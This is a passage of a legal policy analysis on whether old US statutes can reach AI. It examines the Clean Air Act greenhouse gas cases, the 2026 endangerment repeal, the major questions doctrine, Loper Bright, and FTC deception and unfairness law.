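The Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute about stationary sources of pollution, which range from power plants to large boilers. Under the Clean Air Act, companies need one permit to build or substantially alter a source that could emit more than a set tonnage of "any air pollutant", and another to operate it. EPA believed that once it regulated greenhouse gases from cars, those gases automatically counted towards the thresholds for both permits.

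Congress had set the thresholds with pollutants such as soot and sulphur dioxide in mind. Burning fuel produces carbon dioxide in far greater quantities, so an ordinary hotel or office building might emit 250 tons a year. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court repeated the agency's own projections of what would follow:

| | Permits to build or alter | Permits to operate |
|---|---|---|
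| Threshold in the Act | 250 tons a year (100 for some kinds of plant) | 100 tons a year |
| Without greenhouse gases | About 800 applications a year | Fewer than 15,000 sources |
| With greenhouse gases | Nearly 82,000 applications a year | About 6.1 million sources |
| Yearly administrative cost | From $12 million to over $1.5 billion | From $62 million to $21 billion |

EPA agreed that this would be absurd. It raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, at least at first, and planned to consider smaller sources later.

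Scalia, writing for five justices on this point, rejected both steps. EPA could not replace a number that Congress had written into the Act. It also had no need to, because "any air pollutant" in these provisions did not have to include greenhouse gases. In several parts of the Act, EPA had for decades read the same phrase more narrowly than the general definition. In the permit programmes, for instance, it counted only pollutants that it already regulated. Scalia wrote that the general definition is "not a command to regulate" but a description of what EPA may consider regulating. An operative provision covers a substance only if the provision makes sense with that substance included.

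But the Court let EPA regulate most of the emissions it wanted to. A plant that needs a construction permit anyway, because of its other pollutants, must use the best available technology to control each pollutant "subject to regulation" under the Act. The justices voted seven to two to let EPA apply this requirement to greenhouse gases. Such plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources. The additional plants EPA had hoped to cover produced about 3 percent. In its 2026 repeal, EPA says that the Court "largely rejected" its approach. That is true by number of plants, but it is misleading because the excluded plants produced so little of the emissions.

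Breyer, writing for the four justices who dissented on the first point, would have left both "any air pollutant" and the tonnage figure alone. He proposed instead to read an unwritten exception into the word "source", for places that emit so little greenhouse gas that regulating them would be absurd. Scalia's solution also required an exception that Congress had not written, but he read it into "any air pollutant". Neither reading is clearly more faithful to the text, but Breyer's would have let EPA require permits from very large emitters of greenhouse gases that had no other reason to need a permit.

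In AI cases, too, courts could easily read a defined term more narrowly in some provisions than in others. Suppose a statute requires companies to report every instance in which their product gives a customer dangerous instructions. A ladder maker might manage this, since its leaflet is either right or wrong. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could produce thousands of such instances a day. A court might accept that the chatbot meets the statute's general definition of a product and still refuse to apply the reporting duty to it. A lawyer who has shown that a definition covers AI therefore still has to check each provision that uses the term, especially those with numbers in them.

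### The repeal of 2026

President Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding on his first day back in office in January 2025. EPA proposed to withdraw the finding that summer and received about 572,000 written comments. The final rule, published on 18 February 2026, rescinded the finding and every greenhouse gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines. EPA calls it the largest deregulatory action in American history and expects it to save more than $1.3 trillion.

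The proposal had included the argument that the scientific evidence no longer supported the finding. This argument drew on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. Two environmental groups sued over how the department had run the panel, and in January 2026 a federal court declared that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings and have balanced membership. EPA left the scientific argument out of the final rule. It said that the Administrator still had concerns about the science, but that the agency had no authority under section 202 to resolve them.

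The remaining grounds for the repeal are almost entirely legal, which makes it more ambitious. If EPA had said only that the evidence was weak, a later administration could have weighed it again. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks the repeal, points out that if courts agree that EPA lacks authority, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act either.

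EPA gave five reasons and said that each would be enough on its own.

EPA now reads "air pollution" in section 202 as local or regional pollution that harms people through exposure. It cites the term's ordinary meaning when Congress enacted the provision and its own practice before 2009. In at least fifteen earlier rules under the provision, EPA had regulated only pollutants that Congress had named, such as carbon monoxide.

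EPA says its predecessors' position rested on "a profound misreading" of *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It argues that the Court interpreted "air pollutant", which the Act defines, and did not need to interpret "air pollution", which the Act does not define. EPA also stresses that the Court expressly declined to decide whether the agency had to find a danger.

EPA is right on the second point, but the first is much harder to accept. Besides ruling on the definition, Stevens wrote that EPA has "statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases" by new cars, and the petition before him concerned only climate change. If section 202 could never apply to global pollution, the Court would have had no reason to send the case back for a judgment about danger. EPA's reading is also close to Scalia's in dissent, where he argued that air pollution means impurities near the ground. Scalia could ask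 the Court to defer to the agency, but EPA now has to persuade judges that its reading is the best one and explain why Congress listed effects on climate among the harms to welfare.

In 2009 EPA claimed "procedural discretion" to issue the finding of danger first and write the standards later. It now says the Clean Air Act requires it to do both at once, so that it considers the standards a finding would require before making one.

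In 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases from all over the world endangered people, and then considered whether American vehicles added to those gases. EPA now says that this approach wrongly separated the danger from the vehicles' contribution to it. On its new reading, it must find that emissions from new American vehicles contribute to the pollution that endangers people, without relying on foreign emissions that the Act does not cover.

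The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), a reply to the repeal, finds that EPA's arguments about the text share the claim that the agency must consider the danger and the standards, including their cost and effectiveness, at the same time. The D.C. Circuit rejected a very similar argument in 2012. The wording doesn't help EPA much either, because "contribute to" implies that something else is also contributing, and section 202 does not say that the other contributors must be American.

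EPA also argues that Congress did not clearly authorise it to regulate greenhouse gases under section 202, as the major questions doctrine requires. It relies on the permit case and on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected EPA's attempt to move power plants away from fossil fuels. Some commenters replied that the doctrine does not apply to section 202 because the 2007 decision had already found the authority there. This is probably EPA's best argument, since it depends least on the wording of the Act and most on how the Court's approach has changed since 2007.

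EPA calls greenhouse gas standards for vehicles futile and says it is unreasonable to impose trillions of dollars in costs for so little effect. It modelled what would happen if every car and truck in the United States, old and new, stopped emitting greenhouse gases. The world would be about 0.013°C cooler in 2050 than it would otherwise be, and about 0.037°C cooler in 2100, when seas would be 1.4 centimetres lower. EPA put the effect of actual standards at perhaps half of this, because they apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate their emissions.

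The figures are small, and anyone who defends the standards has to explain why they are worth the money. But the same argument applies equally to almost any single climate measure in any country. Stevens considered a version of it in 2007, when EPA said that Massachusetts could not sue because limits on American cars would barely affect the climate. He answered that agencies do not usually solve enormous problems "in one fell regulatory swoop". That passage concerned the right to sue, so it does not settle what section 202 requires. Still, the Act already has EPA consider cost later, when it sets the standards.

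The challengers also object to the modelling on procedural grounds. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a coalition of health and environmental groups asked EPA to reconsider the repeal. They said the final rule relied on technical analysis EPA did after the comment period closed, so nobody had a chance to comment on it.

### Two positions at once

In a statement published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, the health and environmental groups that sued say EPA has illegally decided "it is not responsible for protecting us from climate pollution". Oil industry lawyers may also come to dislike that decision, though for a different reason.

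Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies under state law for billions of dollars in climate damages. The companies want the Supreme Court to stop the case, and the Justice Department supports them. It argues that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases and that state courts would otherwise become "super EPAs with global reach". Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported in August that this argument is in tension with EPA's claim that the Act gives it no such role. The department addressed the problem in a footnote to its brief, noting that EPA had not repealed its separate finding for power plants and other stationary sources. But a plan to repeal EPA's carbon standards for power plants had been at the White House since May, and people briefed on the agency's strategy expected it to use the same reasoning as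 the vehicle repeal. Michael Gerrard, a climate law scholar at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the department could still argue that the Constitution reserves such matters for the federal government, but that its case was now weaker.

AI companies face a similar choice. If a company persuades a court that no federal statute covers its chatbot, it gives up the argument that federal law already deals with the subject, which is one of the better arguments for blocking state lawsuits and state AI laws.

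### Where the case stands

Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first challenge, *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (No. 26-1037), in the D.C. Circuit on the day EPA published the repeal. The court has joined several other challenges to it. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main tracks, one led by these organisations and the other by state and local governments. Massachusetts filed the governments' petition in March with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. That case has the same name as the earlier one, *Massachusetts v. EPA*. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side.

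The court has not yet ruled on whether the repeal is lawful. Its most recent order, as summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), dates from 5 October 2026 and decided three preliminary matters:

- It refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues. A group of young people had asked for this on the ground that the extra emissions would threaten their lives and burden their religious freedom. The judges said that they had not met the "stringent" requirements.
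- It refused to put the case on hold while EPA considered the petitions for reconsideration.
- It left a dispute about which documents belong in the official record to the judges who will decide the case.

The court also gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The Climate Litigation Database listed no later ruling as of late November. The repeal has been in effect since 20 April, and carmakers currently have no federal greenhouse gas limits.

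The refusal to suspend the repeal is weak evidence of who will win, because the young people relied on constitutional and religious claims, while the other challengers' arguments are about the Clean Air Act. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, a law review article on the repeal, describes "considerable uncertainty" about whether it will survive. The D.C. Circuit has to follow the 2007 decision, but the Supreme Court does not, and none of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court.

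It will also matter which of EPA's reasons the courts accept. If they accept only the claim that a finding must come with standards, a later administration could make the finding again and issue standards with it. If they accept that "air pollution" covers only local pollution, or that Congress never clearly authorised climate rules, only Congress could restore EPA's authority.

### A slow and reversible kind of coverage

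The Supreme Court settled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant" covers greenhouse gases, and even the EPA of 2026 does not ask for that ruling to be overturned. But the petitioners had asked for limits in October 1999, and the first standards did not appear until May 2010. At that pace, a petition about chatbots filed when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would lead to the first standards in mid-2033.

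The standards lasted less than sixteen years. A later administration removed them without an act of Congress by reinterpreting the same statutory text. A company deciding how much to spend on safety would have good reason to wonder whether AI rules made under an equally general provision would survive a change of administration.

A dedicated statute would not fully solve this, since an unwilling administration can enforce any law weakly and Congress can repeal it. But EPA's repeal of the greenhouse gas rules suggests that specific wording helps, because EPA kept its limits on carbon monoxide and other traditional pollutants from the same vehicles. Politics explains part of the difference, since nobody was campaigning to remove those limits. The law probably explains some of it too, because Congress had named those pollutants in the Act, and EPA could not have said that Congress never meant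 it to regulate them.

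## How courts now read old statutes applied to large new problems

Premise 3 of the argument is that courts would read a broad old statute today as the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act in 2007. This is doubtful because the Court has repeatedly refused since 2021 to let the executive branch take very large actions under general statutory wording, and in 2024 it ended deference to agencies. The refusals seriously obstruct ambitious uses of old law, such as requiring a licence for every frontier AI model, but they hardly affect a suit against one company. The end of deference can help either side.

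### The major questions doctrine

Judges ordinarily ask what a statute's words mean in context, and if the words cover what an agency has done, the agency wins. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's "Major Questions" Doctrine* (2022) explains that a general grant of authority may not be enough in a major questions case. Lawyers had used the term "major questions doctrine" for some time, but the Supreme Court first adopted it in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022).

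Justice Amy Coney Barrett thinks a reasonable reader of statutes expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. She compares this to the common sense people use with everyday instructions. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but most people would doubt that the parent had agreed to it.

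The Court has never issued a fixed checklist, but its opinions keep returning to a few signs:

- The action has vast economic or political significance.
- The agency relies on an old provision that it has rarely used, or that plays only a minor part in the statute.
- The agency has never used the provision in this way before.
- Congress has considered a similar policy and repeatedly declined to enact it.

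Judges also ask whether the action suits the agency's expertise. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, a strong supporter of the major questions doctrine, says in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, that the doctrine matters only when the government would otherwise win. An agency can therefore lose even when it has a good reading of the statute.

### Four defeats for the government

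Between 2021 and 2023, the Court decided four such cases against the government, each by six votes to three:

| Case | Wording of the statute | What the government tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Stop evictions during the pandemic |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million workers, with testing as an alternative |
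| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency | Cancel $430 billion of student debt |

The eviction and workplace decisions were emergency rulings. In the eviction case, a public health agency was trying to regulate housing, at a cost of nearly $50 billion. In the workplace case, the majority stressed that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in half a century.

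On the same day as the workplace ruling, however, the Court voted five to four to let the Department of Health and Human Services require vaccination for millions of health care workers. The department's statute did not mention vaccines either, but it let the department set safety requirements for health facilities, and the government already regularly required their staff to take precautions. The Court can therefore uphold a large action under general wording if it resembles the agency's normal work.

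*West Virginia v. EPA* was about the Clean Power Plan, which EPA issued in 2015 under section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act. EPA had used this provision only a handful of times since 1970, and had always based its limits on how a plant could run more cleanly. The new limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them that way. Owners would have to generate less power, invest in gas, wind or solar, or buy emission allowances. EPA expected coal's share of US electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

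The plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and EPA repealed it in 2019. But an appeals court threw out the repeal, so the Supreme Court ruled on the plan anyway. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, found all the usual signs: the provision was an old and rarely used gap filler, EPA had admitted that running the electricity grid was outside its traditional expertise, and Congress had rejected carbon trading many times. He called the word "system", taken out of context, "an empty vessel".

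*West Virginia v. EPA* left *Massachusetts v. EPA* in place, because it decided what kind of limit EPA could set, not whether carbon dioxide is a pollutant. But in 2007 Stevens gave no weight to later Congresses' refusal to cap emissions, while in 2022 Roberts counted a similar refusal against EPA. An AI company could therefore cite the AI bills that have stalled in Congress against an agency that claims a large new power. The argument would be weaker than it was for carbon trading, because a court can infer less from a bill that never gets out of committee than from a policy Congress has considered and rejected.

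### The tariff ruling of 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President respond to foreign threats after declaring an emergency. It allows him to "regulate" importation, among other things, but does not mention tariffs. President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources*, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

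The six justices in the majority agreed on reasons that do not depend on any special doctrine. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, and the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included a power to tax. Justice Elena Kagan noted that the Act combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction. That makes 99 possible actions, and apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue.

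But the justices did not agree about the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps:

- Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine. They pointed out that no President had used the Act for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that the sums involved were far larger than in earlier cases.
- Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of the Act gave the same answer.
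- Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito accepted the doctrine but dissented. They thought the Act was clear enough, partly because President Nixon had defended a 10 percent tariff in 1971 under the same words in an earlier statute. They also thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all.

So six justices accept the doctrine, but only three used it to strike down the tariffs. Even its supporters disagree about what it requires, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes that four opinions embrace it in different ways. As Barrett understands him, Gorsuch would always require Congress to speak precisely when it delegates a major power, while she would accept less obvious clues from the context. An agency defending a major AI rule under a general statute would therefore have a better chance of persuading Barrett than Gorsuch.

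The disagreement about foreign affairs matters for AI because export law is one of the main statutes that might be applied to it. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open whether the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. Gorsuch suggested that the doctrine may have less force where the President and Congress both have constitutional authority. Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies outright, so an agency cannot escape the doctrine just by declaring AI an emergency.

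At most three justices have shown that they would apply the major questions doctrine in a foreign affairs case, and so far only to tariffs. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr concludes that it remains unsettled whether or how the Court will apply the doctrine in such cases (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs*, 2026). A rule about AI exports is probably safer than a domestic AI rule of the same size, but the government would still have to show that the statute's ordinary meaning covers it.

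### The case for and against the doctrine

Supporters see the doctrine as a way to keep major decisions with elected legislators. Boykin (2024) argued in the Mississippi Law Journal that deference had let agencies expand their own power unless Congress had clearly limited it. On this view, the legislature itself should have decided matters beyond a certain threshold.

The tariff opinions add a practical argument for reading delegations of power to the President narrowly. Whether a court reads a statute too broadly or too narrowly, Congress must pass a new law to correct the mistake. The President can veto a law that takes power away, but will usually be glad to sign one that grants more. This is a good reason for caution, especially with emergency powers. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations for emergencies and national security are open to abuse, but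 rejects Gorsuch's remedy.

Critics of the major questions doctrine reply that Congress sometimes writes broadly on purpose. The Environmental Law Institute has published an argument that Congress meant the Clean Air Act to let EPA address new pollution problems as they arose, and that courts mostly respected this for fifty years. Kagan says that in earlier cases the Court used the doctrine to override the best reading of a statute, rather than to find it. Barrett shares this concern, so she rejects the strongest version of the doctrine. She asks "who are we to get in the way?" if the Constitution lets Congress hand over a power.

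Gorsuch thinks Kagan is inconsistent because she read broad words broadly in the eviction, vaccine, power plant and student loan cases but read "regulate" narrowly in the tariff case. Kagan answers that ordinary interpretation doesn't always favour the government, because Congress writes different statutes in different ways. Her count of the 99 actions supports her, since it gives a reason from the Act itself to exclude tariffs.

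Another complaint is that nobody can say in advance what counts as a major question. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a California Law Review article, says the doctrine has no precise definition and that the Court should apply it restrictively. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA* is more sympathetic to the Court's wariness of agencies, but it also says the 2022 opinion gave lower courts little guidance.

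The underlying disagreement is over whether broad wording shows that Congress wanted an agency to deal with problems nobody had foreseen, or only that Congress never considered the power the agency now claims. The answer surely differs between statutes. A general presumption against reading statutes broadly fits the ban on unfair methods of competition badly, because Congress left that ban open on purpose, but it fits a rarely used gap-filling provision like section 111(d) much better.

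### The end of deference

For forty years after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The six justices in the majority held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may consider the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the law, but they may not adopt it merely because the statute is unclear.

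Some commentators saw this as bad news for AI regulation. The New Lines Institute (2024) warned that agencies in highly technical fields would struggle most to persuade judges who are not experts, and thought AI might be the most affected field. Brookings' *As technology races forward* argues that *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia* together severely weakened the agencies that would have to deal with AI first.

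That is only partly right. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still defer considerably to an agency's findings of fact. An agency deciding whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon is mostly finding facts. It would be answering a question of law if it decided whether a chatbot is an "article", but its technical knowledge would not help much with that anyway.

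Agencies that don't want to regulate have also lost deference. EPA didn't want to regulate in 2007, and it lost even under *Chevron* because the Court found the text unambiguous. If an agency now says its statute does not cover AI, a court that can hear the challenge owes that view no deference. Once the Supreme Court has settled what the statute means, a new administration cannot simply adopt a different reading, as it sometimes could under *Chevron*.

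Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to define a particular term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute is that the agency gets to choose. The judge decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act works roughly this way. EPA exercises "judgment" about whether a pollutant is dangerous, but a court decides what "air pollutant" means.

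Wording like this can help the government in large cases too. In *Learning Resources*, the majority distinguished a 1976 decision upholding fees on imported oil. The trade statute in that case let the President take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and the emergency powers act has no comparable phrase. Section 111 also lets EPA determine the "best system", but EPA still lost in *West Virginia* because the system it chose was too far from anything it had done before. For AI, an agency would want a statute that gives it discretion and has long supported the same kind of action.

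### The greenhouse gas case under today's rules

If *Massachusetts v. EPA* first reached the Supreme Court today, the challengers would still have some advantages. Section 202 is the Act's central provision on vehicle emissions. EPA had written emission standards for cars for decades, and the challengers wanted another of the same general kind. The words "any air pollutant" are also much more definite than "system".

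The other signs weigh against reading the Clean Air Act to cover greenhouse gases. EPA itself had said that limits on these gases would have enormous consequences. It had never used section 202 to address climate change, and Congress had repeatedly declined to set binding limits. Justice Stevens could dispose of these points quickly in 2007, but a court today would have to spend much longer on them. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* noted in February 2026 that three of the four dissenters from 2007, Roberts, Thomas and Alito, were still on the Court. All three were also in the majority in *West Virginia*.

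The challengers would probably lose, though the case might be close if Barrett treated the breadth of the definition as a sufficient clue. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim. The 2007 decision at least supports regulating greenhouse gases, and even a sceptical justice might hesitate to overrule it. An agency that relied on an old statute to regulate AI on a similar scale would face the major questions doctrine without such a precedent.

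### Three possible actions on AI

The major questions doctrine threatens some government actions on AI more than others. Congress can satisfy it by clearly authorising an AI rule, although a vaguely drafted AI statute could run into it later. Agencies also do many things that are too small or too familiar to raise a major question. People who apply the doctrine to AI tend to overstate it as a general threat. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, for example, calls it a "shark in the water" ready to obstruct any action by Congress or an agency. The following three invented examples are ordered from least to most exposed.

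Suppose the FTC sues a company for advertising that human lawyers check every answer from its legal advice chatbot, when nobody does. The major questions doctrine poses very little risk to this suit. The Commission has sued companies over false advertising for generations under one of the main provisions of its statute, and the case affects one firm. The newness of chatbots doesn't matter, because the claim is about a false statement to customers. The company would do better to dispute the facts than to invoke the doctrine. The risk would grow if the Commission argued that every chatbot that makes a mistake deceives its users, since that theory would make the Commission the regulator of the whole industry.

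Next, suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission orders a recall of a talking bear because its AI system tells children how to light matches. The economic stakes are still small, and the Commission routinely handles recalls of dangerous toys. But the defect is in what the toy says, not in a sharp edge or a loose battery, so the manufacturer could call the recall a break with past practice. That probably would not make it a major question. The manufacturer's better argument would be that the statute's definitions do not cover this kind of defect. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that for itself, which makes the recall more vulnerable than the false advertising suit. A recall over an overheating battery would be about as vulnerable as that suit.

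If the Commerce Department barred companies from releasing a frontier model to anyone, including Americans, without a licence, and cited export law as its authority, the rule would have nearly every sign of a major question. It would control a large and politically important industry, and the department would be using a law about foreign trade to decide what Americans may use at home. The rule would also break sharply with practice. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described even the department's June 2026 order, which covered foreign nationals' use of two models from one company, as an unprecedented use of export control law. Congress's failure to pass an AI law would also count against the rule.

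A different statute might not solve the problem. The Institute for Law & AI considered the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that let the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its licensing conditions. But no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, not even during the pandemic, and the Institute called the idea unprecedentedly aggressive. An AI company's lawyer would cite that history in court. The version of the Act the Institute examined was also due to expire in September 2025.

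Thorlin (2026) is similarly doubtful about broad controls. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The government may be able to get some of the effects of licensing without a published rule. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's unreleased AI framework as a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. Judges would find it hard to apply the major questions doctrine to such a system until someone challenged it and the government said which statute it relied on.

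The Commerce Department could make its licence rule easier to defend in court by limiting it to exports. It could then argue that the doctrine applies weakly, if at all, to foreign affairs, and several justices would be receptive. But a company could still release a dangerous model to customers in the United States without permission.

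## Consumer protection law and AI

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the federal law that most resembles the Clean Air Act's general grant of authority. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and directs the FTC to prevent them. The Supreme Court had to decide that carbon dioxide was an "air pollutant" before section 202 of the Clean Air Act could apply to it. A court can apply section 5 to a chatbot without classifying the chatbot, because the ban concerns what a company does, whatever technology it uses.

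The FTC Act exempts banks, airlines, telephone companies when they act as carriers, and most non-profit organisations, but it covers a company that sells AI subscriptions. Meeting the legal condition for action is harder than establishing coverage. The FTC usually has to prove, company by company, that a particular practice was deceptive or unfair, whereas EPA could make one finding about greenhouse gases and then write standards for every carmaker.

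### Deception

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, set out the test for deception in a 2024 dissent printed with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), a notice about a settlement with an AI company. The Commission must show three things:

- The company made a representation, left something out or followed some practice. An implied claim counts as well as an express one.
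- This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances. The Commission does not have to find anyone who was in fact misled, or prove that the company meant to mislead them.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", is typical of the agency's AI cases. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC made the order final in February 2025, after the change of administration. Two months later, it accused another company, Workado,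 of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when it was 53 percent accurate in tests on general writing.

False claims about what AI products can do are easy cases for the FTC because it only has to compare an advertisement with a product, as it would for a diet pill. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC still brings these cases but avoids legal theories that might hold back innovation.

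Deception law can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. Several leading AI developers made safety commitments at the White House in late September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, that the FTC can enforce such commitments. A company that publicly says outside auditors check its models, when they do not, has made a false representation. The Commission would still have to show that the promise was material to consumers, which may be difficult if they subscribed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as help with spreadsheets. Deception law holds companies only to the claims they make, so it cannot set a minimum level of safety for companies that promise little or nothing.

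### An implied promise of accuracy

In July 2026 the Commission proposed a much broader use of the same test. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deception to companies that market AI systems. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect these systems to aim for accuracy and objectivity, partly because of how companies advertise them. A company that secretly distorts the answers to serve an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving consumers. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, a model's unintended false statements. A company can reduce its risk by disclosing the steering, though Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI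 products and services* notes that the disclosure would have to be clear and repeated.

This is a plausible reading of section 5, which has always covered implied claims, and many people do ask chatbots for facts. But it is hard to decide which changes make a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. A lending model trained on decades of discriminatory decisions may underestimate how reliably some applicants repay, in which case correcting the bias makes it more accurate. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups urged the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

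The proposal also targets state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the order allowed 90 days, so the Commission was more than three months late. The Commission voted 2–0 to publish, and it singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output. It argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict with it.

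Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether section 5 conflicts with Colorado's law and would not have to agree with the FTC. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls a policy statement the least binding form of agency guidance and notes that nearly all of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The Commission took comments until 31 July and appears not to have issued a final version.

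The proposal shows a risk of relying on section 5's general wording. Congress left "deceptive" undefined so that the ban could cover new frauds. But this also lets each set of commissioners decide which AI practices they consider fraudulent, and a future majority could pursue companies that fail to correct bias.

### Unfairness

Unfairness matters more for safety than deception does, because the FTC can use it against a company that hasn't misled anyone. Congress added the current unfairness test to the FTC Act in 1994 as section 5(n), largely following the FTC's 1980 policy statement. The FTC has to prove each element of the test.

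The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The injury is usually lost money or damage to health. The 1980 statement excluded trivial and speculative harm, but said that a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm can be substantial.

The injury must be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid. A warning helps the company meet this challenge if consumers could understand and act on it. It helps much less if the danger is hidden, or if the product is sold mainly on the promise that consumers can trust its answers.

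Finally, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. The result often depends on how broadly the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is "selling a chatbot", the benefits to millions of users will outweigh almost any injury. If it is "selling a chatbot without checking whether it recommends mixing bleach with acid", the only benefit is the money the company saved by not checking. In the earlier example of the customer who inhaled chlorine gas, the chatbot company would argue for the broad description and the FTC for the narrow one.

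The Commission may also consider established public policy, but section 5(n) bars it from basing an unfairness finding mainly on such policy. It could not, for instance, call a model unfair mainly because the model undermines democratic debate.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid shows how well the test can work. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families or called the police. In one case, according to the complaint, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also said that Rite Aid failed to test the system's accuracy and used poor images, and that the system sent more false alerts in areas where Black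 or Asian residents were the largest group.

Shoppers could hardly avoid a system they did not know about, and wrong matches do not prevent theft. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. The Commission was able to act under existing law even though there was no federal statute on facial recognition.

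The deletion requirement is one of the FTC's stronger tools because it takes away what a company gained from the practice. But it would be far harder to impose on a frontier model that cost billions of dollars to train and that thousands of businesses use. A judge might accept that some of the training data was unlawful and still think destroying the model went too far.

### A hotel chain and a cancer laboratory

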